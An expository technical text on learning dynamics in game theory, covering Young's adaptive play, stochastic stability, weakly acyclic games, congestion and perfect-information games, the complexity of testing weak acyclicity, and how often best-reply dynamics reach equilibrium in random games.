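Suppose the players have failed to coordinate in every play they remember, so that each play was (U, R) or (D, L). Let q be the share that were (U, R). The row player expects 1 − q from U and √2·q from D, and so chooses U if q is below 1/(1 + √2), about 0.414. The column player expects √2·q from L and 1 − q from R, and so chooses R under the same condition. The next play is therefore (U, R) if q is below 0.414 and (D, L) if it is above, so the players fail to coordinate again.

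The irrational payoff makes the threshold irrational. Since q is a ratio of whole numbers, it never equals the threshold, and neither player is ever indifferent. If m = k = 3 and the first three plays are (U, R), the players then alternate forever between two plays of (D, L) and two of (U, R). They always switch actions at the same time because they have identical evidence.

Any difference between what the players see can break this pattern. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, prove that in two-by-two coordination games any k smaller than m is enough for play to reach a convention. Young's condition requires m ≥ 3 when k = 1. Solving the equations for the 16 possible memories in the game with payoffs of 0 and 1 shows that with m = 2 and k = 1, players who remember two plays of (A, B) still reach a convention,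 after 7.75 periods on average.

Khan proves that m ≥ 3k is enough in any two-player weakly acyclic game, however long the paths are. This bound suffices because the two players take turns along a shortest path. A player who has just moved has to repeat that action for only one run before moving again, and so never needs plays from more than three runs back. If L is 10, Young's condition requires a memory twelve times the sample size, while Khan's requires only three times the sample size.

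With three or more players, Khan gives a limit on k that depends on the number of actions. For three players with two actions each, the limit is m/2. The proof counts each action of the other players at most once before the last player moves, but this count is not always right. In the running example, the path from (1,0,0) takes player 1 from 1 to 0 and back to 1 before player 3 moves, so Young's limit of m/6 is safer for that game.

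### Games where play never settles

Adaptive play can fail to reach a convention even when the game has a strict equilibrium. According to Bokrantz, Young showed this with a two-player game that has a best-reply cycle of length twelve. If the initial memory contains only actions from the cycle, the players may never try the equilibrium actions.

Khan gives a smaller game with the same defect, much like the three-by-three game of Yongacoglu and colleagues. Each player has three actions, and when both players use only the first two, they play matching pennies for payoffs of 1 and 2. If both choose the third action, they reach the only pure equilibrium and get 3 each, but if only one does, both get 0.

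Suppose neither player's third action appears in the memory. Against any sample a player draws, the third action then has an expected payoff of 0, while the other two each give at least 1, so neither player ever chooses the third action. This holds for every m and k, so a longer memory or a smaller sample does not change the result.

Some games that are not weakly acyclic do settle, though, because a sample can contain a mixture of actions and the best reply to a mixture may lead out of a cycle. The following game, constructed for this purpose, is matching pennies with a cautious third action for the row player:

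| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Best replies to single profiles cycle among the four profiles without an X, so the game is not weakly acyclic. With k = 1, adaptive play that starts in one of these four profiles never leaves them. But with k = 2, the row player may sample one H and one T. Against that sample, H and T each have an average payoff of 1 and X has 1.5, so X is the best reply. Once the row player has chosen X twice, the column player may sample both of those plays and reply with X.

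If m = 8, the players have a positive chance of reaching the convention (X, X) from every memory, so they reach it with probability 1. Weak acyclicity is thus sufficient for adaptive play to settle when samples are small enough, but it is not necessary. It is both necessary and sufficient when players move one at a time and see the current profile.

### What occasional mistakes add

Young also studied a version of the process in which each player, with a small probability ε, chooses an action at random instead of a best reply. Play then never settles permanently, because enough mistakes in a row will upset any convention. The process has a unique long-run distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state of the memory.

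As ε tends to zero, nearly all of this time goes to certain conventions, which Young called stochastically stable. Which ones they are depends on how many mistakes it takes to get from one convention to another. Bokrantz illustrates this with a stag hunt:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player does better with Hare when more than a third of the sample is Hare. With k = 10 and a memory of at least 30 plays, four mistaken Hares are enough to upset the Stag convention. Players in the other role may sample all four and reply with Hare, and their replies then lead players in the first role to switch too. Upsetting the Hare convention takes seven mistaken Stags. For small ε, the time spent at Stag relative to Hare is therefore roughly proportional to ε³, so a tenfold drop in ε reduces it about a thousandfold. In the long run, players mostly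 choose Hare, although both would get twice as much if they chose Stag.

Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. These losses are 2 and 2 at Hare, and 1 and 1 at Stag. Young proved that in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, if one risk-dominates the other, only that one can be stochastically stable. If neither does, both may be. Larger games have no such simple rule, but *The Evolution of Conventions* gives a general method for them, based on counting the mistakes needed to move between conventions. According to Holdahl and van den Nouweland, the sample size does not affect which equilibrium is selected in two-by-two coordination games.

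In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) applies this kind of counting to a related model of property in marriage. People reply to what everyone did in the previous period, with some inertia and error. A couple can agree that the man owns everything, that the woman does, or that they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and the partner 1, joint owners get 3 each, and a couple who disagree get nothing.

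If men own everything, women prefer to propose joint ownership once a quarter of men propose it. If joint ownership is the norm, three-eighths of one sex would have to offer the other sole ownership before the other did better by claiming it. Joint ownership is therefore harder to dislodge, and it is the stochastically stable norm. Young warns against taking the result too literally, but it is fairly generally true that when a norm leaves one group badly off, few deviations are needed to make that group switch.

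All these results depend on how players draw their samples. Bokrantz describes a 1995 variant by Hurkens in which a player can draw the same play more than once. Every draw in a sample may then be the same mistake, so in the stag hunt one mistake can be enough to move players away from either convention. Both conventions keep a positive share of the time as ε tends to zero, and risk dominance no longer determines which one players follow in the long run.

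### What Young did and did not prove

Later papers often cite Young's 1993 article in connection with other processes. *On incremental deployability* (2018), for instance, traces weak acyclicity to the article, discusses players who make better replies in random turns, and then cites the article for the convergence of no-regret dynamics, which are learning methods under which players eventually do about as well on average as they would have done with any one fixed action. Young's process, adaptive play, differs from both random-turn better replies and no-regret dynamics. Johnston and colleagues credit a regret-based result to Marden, Arslan and Shamma, who published it in 2007.

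Young's 1993 theorem establishes convergence for adaptive play, in which every player chooses in every period on the basis of a sample. The most common summary is that he proved convergence for players who move in random turns, but no choice of m and k turns adaptive play into one-at-a-time play. The theorem also needs a condition on the sample size, which has no counterpart when players take turns and see the current profile.

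The two results share the block argument. Once Young had defined the graph, the result for random turns was easy to derive, and Milchtaich's 1996 proof establishes it in a more general form. Young's slides on strategic learning, hosted by Brookings (2016), separately state a result for turns, in which one player moves at a time and picks a better reply at random. Young notes that each player has to know what the others are doing.

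What Young's 1993 article does contain is the idea of weakly acyclic games, the theorem on sampled memories and the analysis of mistakes.

### Other ways of replying

Young's proof relies very little on the assumption that players choose best replies. Each player who moves along the path replies to a sample that contains only one action for each of the other roles. Players who have not yet moved may still draw a mixed starting sample, but any reply to it is sufficient if they can repeat that reply.

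Khan builds on this observation to prove more generally that play reaches a convention with probability 1 if the game is weakly acyclic, the samples are small enough and every player's rule for choosing actions is "responsive". A responsive rule meets two conditions whenever a sample shows only one action for each other role. First, the player must have a positive chance of choosing each best reply. Second, if those actions belong to a strict equilibrium, the player may choose only a best reply or an action that their own role has used within memory. The second condition makes conventions last, since in a convention the only remembered action for each role is its equilibrium action.

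Responsive rules include some kinds of better reply, mixtures of best replies and imitation, and rules with inertia. Pure imitation is not responsive, because a player who only copies others in the same role may never try the action that the path requires.

Khan also asks which rule serves its users best when mistakes are possible. An extremely optimistic player replies to whichever action in the sample would allow the highest payoff. In two-player weakly acyclic games with k ≤ m/3, the convention that such players like best is always stochastically stable. A single mistake in their favour is enough to bring it about, because they can keep sampling that mistake and replying to it until the other side adjusts. If two populations bargain over a pie and only one is extremely optimistic, that population can end up with almost all of the pie.

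Jensen and colleagues extend the theorem to games in which each role has several types of player with different payoffs. People keep a separate record for each type, and the condition k ≤ m/(L + 2) has to hold for each record. To keep these records, everyone has to learn the types of the people who have just played. If people saw only actions, they could take a chance run of one type for a change in behaviour, and play could then drift away from an equilibrium even if no one made mistakes.

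Other extensions drop the assumption of weak acyclicity and prove convergence to a set of profiles instead of a single one. In Hurkens's variant, play settles in a minimal curb set ("closed under rational behaviour"). Such a set contains every best reply to any belief about play within it, and no smaller set inside it does the same. A strict equilibrium is the simplest case. Khan's three-by-three game has a second minimal curb set, the four profiles that play could not leave. In the game with the cautious action X, the corresponding four profiles are not a curb set, because X is the best reply to an even mixture of H and T.

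Play inside a larger curb set is harder to describe. Aurell and Karreskog argue that Young's finite memory produces artificial behaviour around equilibria in which players randomise, because the order of the remembered plays affects what happens next. In their two-player alternative, memory is infinite but players are more likely to sample recent plays. The chance of drawing the play from τ periods ago is (1 − β)β^(τ−1), where β is between 0 and 1. As mistakes become rare, play concentrates on minimal curb sets, as in Hurkens's model. For games without ties in which these sets have at most two actions per player, Aurell and Karreskog also prove that play stays close to an equilibrium within them, which may be one where both players randomise.

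## Which games are weakly acyclic, and how can one tell?

The guarantee for random turns and Young's theorem on adaptive play both assume a weakly acyclic game. Simon and Wojtczak point out in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs* that these games have no known neat structural description, unlike games with an exact potential. One can still show that a game is weakly acyclic by proving that it belongs to a known family of such games, checking a condition that implies weak acyclicity, or searching the graph of best replies directly.

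### Congestion games

In a congestion game, players choose among shared options, such as roads, and the payoff from an option depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal showed in 1973 that these games have a potential if all players value the options alike. Suppose an option with m users gives each of them a payoff of S(m). The potential is the total, over all options, of S(1) + S(2) + … + S(m), where m is the option's current number of users.

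For example, suppose option A gives each user a payoff of 6, 4 or 2 when it has one, two or three users, and option B gives each user 5, 3 or 1. With three players on A, the potential is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. If one of them moves to B, that player's payoff rises by 3, from 2 to 5. The potential also rises by 3, to 6 + 4 + 5 = 15. These games are therefore acyclic.

In his 1996 article, Milchtaich lets players value the options differently, like animals with different diets choosing where to feed. Each player picks one option, and a player's payoff from it never rises when others join. With only two options, such a game is still acyclic. Suppose it had a cycle, and consider the player whose move makes option 2 as crowded as it ever gets. That player prefers option 2 even then, and at every other point on the cycle option 2 is no more crowded and option 1 is no less crowded. The player would therefore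 never move back, but the cycle requires the player to do so.

With three players and three options, best replies can cycle, as in the six-profile example from the section on random draws. But Milchtaich constructs a path to equilibrium from every profile by letting one more player move at each stage. Stage i begins with players 1 to i − 1 already at best replies, and only players 1 to i may move during it.

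Player i switches to a best reply, which crowds some option. Someone there may now prefer to leave, which crowds another option, and so on. Each mover chose an option even with the extra user there, and no later move in the chain makes that option less attractive compared with the others. Each player therefore moves at most once, and the chain has at most i moves.

The option that player i left may now have one fewer user. Another player may move in to fill the gap, which opens a gap elsewhere. In this second chain nobody returns to an option they have left, so with r options it has at most i(r − 1) moves. Stage i thus takes at most ri moves, and the n stages together take at most r·n(n + 1)/2. For ten players and three options this is 165 moves, in a game with 59,049 profiles.

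The construction requires every player to add equally to the crowding. Milchtaich gives an example with three players, of weights 1, 2 and 3, who each have only two options worth considering. The options can be labelled left and right so that, with the players arranged in a circle, each wants to do the opposite of the player before them. Three players cannot all do this, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

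### Games solvable by removing never-best replies

The section on rounds introduced games that we can solve by repeatedly removing never-best replies, and a weak potential for them, the average height of the players' actions. A game from Apt and Simon shows how it works. One player chooses a row and the other a column, each from A, B and C, and their best replies are:

| Other player's action | Row player's best reply | Column player's best reply |
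|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | B | A or C |
| C | A | B |

Row C is never a best reply, so we remove it first. Column B was a best reply only to row C, so we remove it next, followed by row B and then column C. Only (A, A) is left. An action's height is the number of removals before its own, so row C has height 0, column B height 1, row B height 2 and column C height 3. The two remaining actions have height 4.

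At (C, B) the average height is 0.5. The row player has the lowest action and switches to B, which raises the average to 1.5. The column player now has the lowest action and can switch to A, which raises the average to 3. The row player then switches to A, and play reaches the equilibrium with height 4.

Such a move is always available. If the lowest height in a profile is k, everyone's action is still present after k removals. An action of height k is removed next, because it is not a best reply to anything that remains. Its player's best replies to the current profile survive that removal, so they have a greater height. Other players' best replies may lower the average. At (C, A), for example, the column player gains by switching to B, and the average falls from 2 to 0.5.

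Iimura (2015) proves in *On the IENBR-solvability of two-person finite games* that a two-player game is solvable in this way exactly when it is acyclic under best replies and "strongly solvable". Strong solvability, a condition from Nash, requires that the game have an equilibrium, that combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's from another always give an equilibrium, and that any switch from an equilibrium that leaves the mover's payoff unchanged also lead to an equilibrium. The coordination game from the section on simultaneous moves is acyclic but not strongly solvable, since combining one player's strategy in (A, A) with the other's in (B, B) gives a mismatch, which is not an equilibrium.

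### Games of perfect information

In a game of perfect information, players move one after another down a tree of possible moves and know everything that has happened so far. To fit such a game into this framework, we treat each player's action as a complete plan, with a choice for every point where that player might have to move. Players can then revise their plans between plays of the game.

Kukushkin proved in 2002 that every finite game of this kind is weakly acyclic. It need not be acyclic, as a small example from Milchtaich shows. With the choices renamed, player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 sees this and answers x or y:

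| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1, 0 |
| A | y | 2, 1 |
| B | x | 3, 2 |
| B | y | 0, 3 |

We write player 2's plan as two letters, the answer to A followed by the answer to B. At (A, yx), player 1 gains by switching to B. Player 2 then gains by answering B with y, and may switch from yx to xy. This also changes the answer to A, which doesn't affect player 2's payoff while player 1 plays B. But player 1 now gets 0 and would get 1 from A, so player 1 goes back to A. Player 2 then switches from xy to yx, which restores (A, yx).

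The cycle depends on player 2 making a pointless second change each time. If player 2 changed only the answer to B, the plan would become yy, player 1 would return to A, and play would reach an equilibrium. Both xy and yy are best replies when player 2 chooses between them, so a player 2 who breaks ties at random will eventually choose yy.

Milchtaich's general proof uses a priority rule that allows only changes of plan with no superfluous parts. Suppose play could still cycle under this rule. Among the points in the tree where someone's choice changes during the cycle, take one with no other such point below it. Each choice there leads to a fixed outcome. Under the rule, the player who moves there changes that choice only if play passes through that point and the new outcome is better. The outcomes therefore keep improving for that player, who can never return to the original choice, as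 a cycle would require. If each player moves at only one point in the tree, no superfluous changes are possible, and the game is acyclic even under better replies.

### Coordination and competition

Games in which players want to match their neighbours can also cycle and still be weakly acyclic. Apt and colleagues show that if everyone chooses between the same two colours, a path of at most 2n moves leads to equilibrium from any profile, even if the influence between neighbours runs in only one direction. Players first switch from red to blue until no red player gains by switching, and then from blue to red until no blue player gains. Each switch in the second phase makes red more attractive to the others, so no red player wants to switch to blue. Each phase has at most n moves. With more colours this argument fails, and deciding whether such a game has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete,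 so an efficient general method is unlikely.

In a unilaterally competitive game, any change of strategy that benefits the player making it hurts all the others. Iimura (2017), in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*, proves that these games are weakly acyclic if there are at least three players. Matching pennies is a two-player game of this kind that is not weakly acyclic.

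The proof fixes the action of one player, i, while the others move. Every gain by another player lowers i's payoff, so the negative of i's payoff is a potential for the others, and they reach an equilibrium among themselves. If i can now gain, i switches to a best reply and the others settle again. Iimura shows that with three or more players, i's payoff is then higher than when the others last settled. Since i has finitely many actions, this can happen only finitely often. In matching pennies, which has only two players, the other player's reply cancels whatever i has just gained.

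### A unique equilibrium in every subgame

Holding one player fixed is also the central step in a theorem of Fabrikant and colleagues that applies to games of any type. A subgame here is the game that remains after deleting some of the players' actions but leaving each player at least one.

**Theorem.** If every subgame of a finite game, including the game itself, has exactly one pure equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic under best replies.

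The proof is by induction on the size of the game. A game with one profile is trivially weakly acyclic. Take a larger game with equilibrium e, and suppose that all its smaller subgames are weakly acyclic. Let R be the set of profiles that best-reply paths can reach from some starting profile s, and keep only the actions that appear in R.

Suppose first that these actions include every player's part in e. Let j be a player with more than one action. Some path from s reaches a profile where j plays j's part in e. Fixing j's action there gives a smaller subgame, so a best-reply path in it leads to its only equilibrium, e. The other players still have all their actions, so this is also a best-reply path in the full game, and play can get from s to e.

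Now suppose that some player's action in e is missing. The actions that remain form a smaller subgame with an equilibrium f, and a best-reply path in that subgame leads from s to f. This is also a best-reply path in the full game, because at each profile on it the mover's best replies in the full game lead to profiles in R and are therefore available in the subgame. Thus f is in R. But f is not an equilibrium of the full game, so some player has a best reply that leads away from it. That reply also leads to a profile in R and is therefore available in the subgame, which contradicts f being an equilibrium of the subgame. This completes the proof.

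The routing example in the first section satisfies the theorem's condition if we ignore the handovers that no operator has reason to choose. Deleting an action corresponds to a link breaking, so the condition requires exactly one stable routing after any combination of link failures.

A temporary failure can also start the cycle. If the direct link from operator 2 to the destination breaks, operator 2 sends through 1, operator 1 goes direct, and operator 3 sends through 2. Once the link works again, operator 2 goes direct, which puts the network at a profile on the cycle where two operators can gain by changing routes. Operator 3 could restore the equilibrium by going direct, but if operator 1 moves first, the network continues round the cycle.

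If the operators move in the fixed order 1-3-2, the network stays on this cycle forever. Suppose instead that each turn's operator is drawn independently, with equal probability. Let X be the expected number of turns to reach the equilibrium from a profile where two operators can gain. One draw in three restores the equilibrium, one changes nothing, and one leads to a profile where only one operator can gain. From there, the network takes three turns on average to return to a profile where two can gain. So X = 1 + ⅓X + ⅓(3 + X), which gives X = 6.

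The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The running example is weakly acyclic but fails the condition, because fixing c = 0 leaves players 1 and 2 playing matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. A simpler test by Fabrikant and colleagues covers the example. It says that a three-player game without ties, in which each player has two actions, is weakly acyclic if it has a pure equilibrium. On the cube, each of the equilibrium's three neighbours has an arrow to it. The other four corners form a star, with one corner joined to each of the other three, so they cannot contain a cycle. Any cycle must therefore pass through a neighbour of the equilibrium, where play can leave the cycle and move to the equilibrium.

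### Why extra equilibria can hurt

Yamamori and Takahashi (2002), in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition*, prove that a two-player game is weakly acyclic if every subgame has at least one pure Nash equilibrium. All finite games with an ordinal potential meet this condition. So do supermodular games, in which, roughly, higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others.

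The two-player result has a short explanation when best replies are unique. The two players take turns on a best-reply cycle, so each player's best reply to any action used on the cycle is also on the cycle. If we delete all other actions, any equilibrium of the remaining subgame must lie on the cycle. But at every profile on the cycle, some player would gain by switching actions, so the subgame has no equilibrium. This contradicts the assumption that it has one.

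This reasoning fails for three players, because the actions used on a cycle can form combinations that never occur on it, and one of these combinations may be an equilibrium. Yamamori and Takahashi also found a three-player game with three actions per player that has an equilibrium in every subgame but is not weakly acyclic.

If payoffs can tie, two actions per player are enough for a counterexample. Fabrikant and colleagues give a game with the same ring of six profiles as the routing example. The players who could move from the ring to the equilibrium would get 2 either way, so they have no reason to move. Each tie creates a second equilibrium in the subgame where only the indifferent player has a choice.

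In their four-player example, which has no ties, the players sit in a circle and choose 0 or 1. From (1,0,0,0), player 2 switches to 1 and then player 1 switches to 0, which leads to (0,1,0,0). The single 1 continues round the circle in the same way. At each of the eight profiles on this cycle, the next mover gets 2 and the others get 3. At (1,1,1,1) everyone gets 4, and at the other seven profiles each player's payoff equals their own action. Play cannot leave the cycle, because any move off it gives the mover at most 1.

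Every subgame nevertheless has an equilibrium. If part of the cycle remains after the deletions, play along that part stops at an equilibrium, where the next player to move no longer has the action needed to continue. If none of the cycle remains, the profile in which all players choose their highest remaining action is an equilibrium.

This game also shows where the proof of the theorem needs uniqueness. If we fix player 1's action at 1, the subgame has equilibria at (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,0). The other players may settle at (1,1,0,0), but player 1 then gains by switching to 0, and play continues round the cycle.

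Fabrikant and colleagues work out which sizes of game each condition covers. "Yes" means that the condition guarantees weak acyclicity:

| Size of game | At least one equilibrium in the whole game | At least one in every subgame | At least one in every subgame, no ties | Exactly one in every subgame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, one with two actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two players, three or more actions each | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
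| 2 × 2 × 2 | Only without ties | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 2 × M or 2 × 3 × M, with M at least 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 3 × 3, 2 × 4 × 4 and larger | No | No | No | Yes |
| Four or more players | No | No | No | Yes |

### Searching backwards from the equilibria

A computer can test whether a game given as a full table of payoffs is weakly acyclic by working backwards, much as Apt and Simon do to construct a scheduler. It first marks all pure equilibria. Then, round by round, it marks every profile from which some best reply leads to a marked one. The game is weakly acyclic exactly when the search marks every profile.

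The number of the round in which the search marks a profile is the length of the shortest path from that profile to an equilibrium, so if the search marks every profile, the round numbers form a weak potential. If it stops before then, the unmarked profiles are exactly those from which no path leads to an equilibrium. In the three-by-three game of Yongacoglu and colleagues, the search marks (T, L) and the four profiles one move away from it. It leaves unmarked the other four, where the players are in effect playing matching pennies.

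The search needs to follow each arrow only once. When best replies are unique, each profile has at most one outgoing arrow per player, so the search takes time roughly proportional to the number of payoffs in the table. The search is fast for small games, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. A game with 50 players and two actions each has more than 10¹⁵ profiles.

### Games too large to write out

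Large games are usually described compactly rather than by a full payoff table. A congestion game, for example, can be described by listing the options, the sets of options each player may choose, and the payoff from each option for every number of users. This description may take only a few pages even when the table would be too large to store on any computer. An efficient test for weak acyclicity would have to work from the description without writing out the table.

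Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, show that such a test is very unlikely to exist in general. They prove that deciding whether a game has a trap of more than one profile is PSPACE-complete for several types of compactly described games. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, with no limit on time. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in the class has a fast translation into it. A fast test for weak acyclicity in these games would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

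The proof builds a game whose improving moves simulate a computer with limited memory. Some players' actions represent the contents of the memory, the computer's internal state and where it reads and writes. Another player goes through reading, writing and checking stages, and the payoffs let players improve only by moving in the right order. One round of moves corresponds to one step of the computation. Play reaches an equilibrium if the computation halts and continues for ever otherwise. Deciding whether the game is weakly acyclic is therefore as hard as predicting whether the computation halts.

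The result covers congestion games with player-specific payoffs in which each player can choose a set of options. Milchtaich's 1996 games, where each player chooses a single option, are always weakly acyclic. Allowing players to choose sets can therefore make it intractable to decide whether a game is weakly acyclic.

The result also makes it unlikely that every weakly acyclic game has a short certificate, meaning a proof of weak acyclicity that a computer can check quickly. To prove that a game has a pure equilibrium, it is enough to name one, since anyone can check that no player gains by switching. A certificate of weak acyclicity would have to cover every starting profile, and the paths from some of them may be exponentially long. If every weakly acyclic game had a short certificate, so would every positive answer to a problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists think is false.

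Checking for a unique equilibrium in every subgame is an easier type of problem in theory, but Fabrikant and colleagues see no reason to expect an efficient method for most compact descriptions. They left open the search for conditions that are both broader and easier to check. Zhao and Chai (2024) offer a partial answer in *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications*. They consider sets of profiles in which, for any two, a path of better replies leads from one to the other. For every such set, their condition requires a profile that play can reach from all the set's members and that lies on none of its cycles. In a finite game, this condition is equivalent to weak acyclicity under better replies, because in any weakly acyclic game an equilibrium at the end of a suitable path is such a profile. It is therefore no easier to check. The condition is more useful for infinite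 games, where a search through the profiles could never finish.

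## How often and how fast do random and fixed orders reach an equilibrium?

A backward search can show whether a particular game is weakly acyclic. To find out how common such games are, game theorists draw games at random and work out how often play reaches an equilibrium. In large games with more than two players, play in a fixed rotation almost never reaches one. If each mover is instead drawn independently at random, play reaches an equilibrium in nearly every game that has one, although it may take a very long time.

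### Drawing a game at random

We fix the number of players and the number of actions each has, and draw every player's payoff at every profile independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero. The choice of distribution doesn't matter, because best replies depend only on how a player's payoffs rank. Whatever the others do, each of a player's actions is equally likely to be the best reply, so every pattern of best replies has the same probability. The chance that play succeeds in a random game therefore equals the share of all patterns in which it succeeds.

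No order of play can succeed in a game without a pure equilibrium, so the share of games that have one is an upper limit on how often any order succeeds. With n players and two actions each, there are 2ⁿ profiles, and each is an equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ, since all n players must be at a best reply. The average number of equilibria is therefore exactly 1, and the same holds for any numbers of actions. According to Heinrich and colleagues, Rinott and Scarsini proved in 2000 that the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 in large games. The chance of having none is then 1/e, so about 63% of large games have at least one.

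Play reaches an equilibrium more often in small games. Seven in eight two-player games with two actions each have an equilibrium, and the rest are versions of matching pennies. With three players and two actions each, the share with an equilibrium is 1 − 1/4 + 1/64 − 1/2048, or 76.5%. By the test of Fabrikant and colleagues in the last section, all of the three-player games with an equilibrium are weakly acyclic. Independent draws therefore reach an equilibrium from every starting profile in 76.5% of all such three-player games, the highest share any method could achieve.

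### A fixed rotation almost always fails in large games

The main theorem of Heinrich and colleagues concerns a fixed rotation with more than two players. It depends on q, the smallest number of combinations of opponents' actions that any player can face. This equals the product of the numbers of actions of all the players except one with the most. For three players with 2, 3 and 4 actions, q = 6, and for n players with two actions each, q = 2ⁿ⁻¹.

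**Theorem.** In a random game with n > 2 players, the probability that best replies in a fixed rotation reach a pure equilibrium is at least 1/(4√n·√q) and at most 6n√(log q)/√q.

Here log is the natural logarithm. Apart from factors that grow much more slowly than q, the chance of success falls as 1/√q. For two actions each, the bounds are:

| Players | q | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
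| 10 | 512 | 0.35% | above 100% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 0.008% | 60% |
| 30 | about 537 million | 0.0002% | 3.5% |
| 40 | about 550 billion | 0.000005% | 0.17% |

The upper bound on the probability is 6.6 with ten players and first falls below 1 with 19, so it is uninformative for smaller games. The theorem therefore shows that a rotation fails in very large games, but we need simulations to see what happens in groups of ordinary size.

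The square root appears for the same reason as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If a player in a rotation faces a combination of the others' actions that this player has faced before, the player gives the same reply as last time. The next player then also faces a familiar combination, and play repeats from then on. With q possible combinations, the first repetition typically comes after about √q rounds.

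Until then, every reply is a fresh random draw. A turn ends at an equilibrium only if all the other players are at best replies too, which has a probability of about 1/q or less. A rotation has roughly √q rounds in which to reach an equilibrium, so its overall chance of reaching one is of the order of 1/√q.

Heinrich and colleagues turn this into an upper bound by adding two probabilities. The first, the chance of reaching an equilibrium within t turns, is at most t/q. The second, the chance of reaching one only after r + 1 rounds, is at most exp(−r²/(2q)), because play has probably begun to repeat by then. Setting r at about √(2q log q) makes the second term at most 1/q, so the first term gives most of the bound.

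Drawing the order at random once and then repeating it does not help. Because the payoffs are random, relabelling the players does not affect the chance of reaching an equilibrium, so that chance is the same for every fixed order.

### Two players

With two players, independent draws lead through the same profiles as a rotation, as the section on rounds explained, so both have the same chance of success. Heinrich and colleagues derive this chance exactly. If both players have m actions, it is

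(1/m) · Σₜ Πᵢ (1 − ⌊i/2⌋/m),

where t runs from 1 to 2m, i runs from 1 to t, and ⌊i/2⌋ is i/2 rounded down. For large m this is close to √(π/m).

| Actions each | Exact chance | √(π/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | above 100% |
| 10 | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| 16 | 39.4% | 44.3% |
| 100 | 16.9% | 17.7% |

These figures include games without an equilibrium. When each player has two actions, play reaches an equilibrium whenever there is one. With 100 actions each, about 63% of games have an equilibrium, but play reaches one in only 17% of games.

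In the other 83%, the players end up in a cycle. When m is large, each short cycle length, such as four or six profiles, is about as likely as an equilibrium. Play also settles quickly. When the players take turns, the rest of play is determined once either has faced the same opposing action twice. With 100 actions each, the chance that this hasn't happened after 42 turns is only about 1%.

### Why independent draws do better with more players

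Independent draws behave very differently when there are many players. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which each player has two actions. Heinrich and colleagues quote its result that, in games without ties, the chance that independent draws reach an equilibrium, given that the game has one, tends to 1 as the number of players grows. About 63% of large games of this kind have an equilibrium, so independent draws succeed in about that share.

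Large random games do contain many cycles, but hardly any of them are traps. Consider the smallest possible trap, in which two players go round four profiles while nobody else wants to move. The two players must be playing a version of matching pennies, which has probability 1/8. Each of the other n − 2 players must also be at a best reply at all four profiles, which has probability 1/16 per player. Multiplying by the number of such sets of four profiles gives an average of

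n(n − 1)/16 · 2^(−3(n−2))

traps of this kind per game. For five players this is about one in every 400 games, and for ten players about one in every three million. In the other cycles, somebody can leave. A rotation may pass the same exit every time at a moment when the wrong player has the turn, as it does in the running example. Independent draws will eventually pick the player who can leave.

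Heinrich and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations of small games. For each number of players and actions, they drew 10 batches of 1,000 games and recorded how often play reached an equilibrium. With three or more players, the success rate of independent draws quickly settled near 63%, even with more than two actions each, while that of the rotation kept falling as players or actions were added.

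The simulations also suggest that the rotation's chance of reaching an equilibrium in small games depends mostly on q. For example, q is 16 in games with two players and 16 actions each, three players and four actions each, or five players and two actions each. Games with the same q had roughly the same success rate, close to that given by the two-player formula.

Neither the theorems nor these simulations cover fresh random rounds, so they do not show how often failures like the one in the ladder game occur in random games.

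### Games with ties

Amiet and colleagues also allow ties. Let α be the probability that two independently drawn payoffs are equal. For instance, α is ½ if every payoff is equally likely to be "win" or "lose".

Ties make equilibria far more common, because an indifferent player is also at a best reply. Each player is at a best reply in a given profile with probability (1 + α)/2, so the average number of equilibria is (1 + α)ⁿ. A win-lose game with 100 players has on average about 1.5¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁷. Strict equilibria almost disappear, since their average number is (1 − α)ⁿ. The conventions of Young's adaptive play are all strict equilibria, so a large random game with ties typically has plenty of equilibria for one-at-a-time play to reach but no convention in which adaptive play could settle.

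Play may be unable to reach some of these equilibria. If all n players are indifferent at a profile, nobody has a reason to move away from it or into it. The average number of such isolated profiles is (2α)ⁿ, which grows with n if α is above ½. Amiet and colleagues prove that if α is below ½, play from a given start can reach every equilibrium in nearly all large games. At ½, there is a substantial chance that some equilibria are unreachable, and above ½ the number of unreachable ones grows without limit.

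Ties also create traps, because indifferent players do not break up a cycle. The average number of four-profile traps changes roughly as (2·((1 + α)/2)⁴)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows if α is below 2^(3/4) − 1, or about 0.68, and grows if α is above it. For positive α below that value, Amiet and colleagues showed that large games almost never have traps, so random play reaches an equilibrium.

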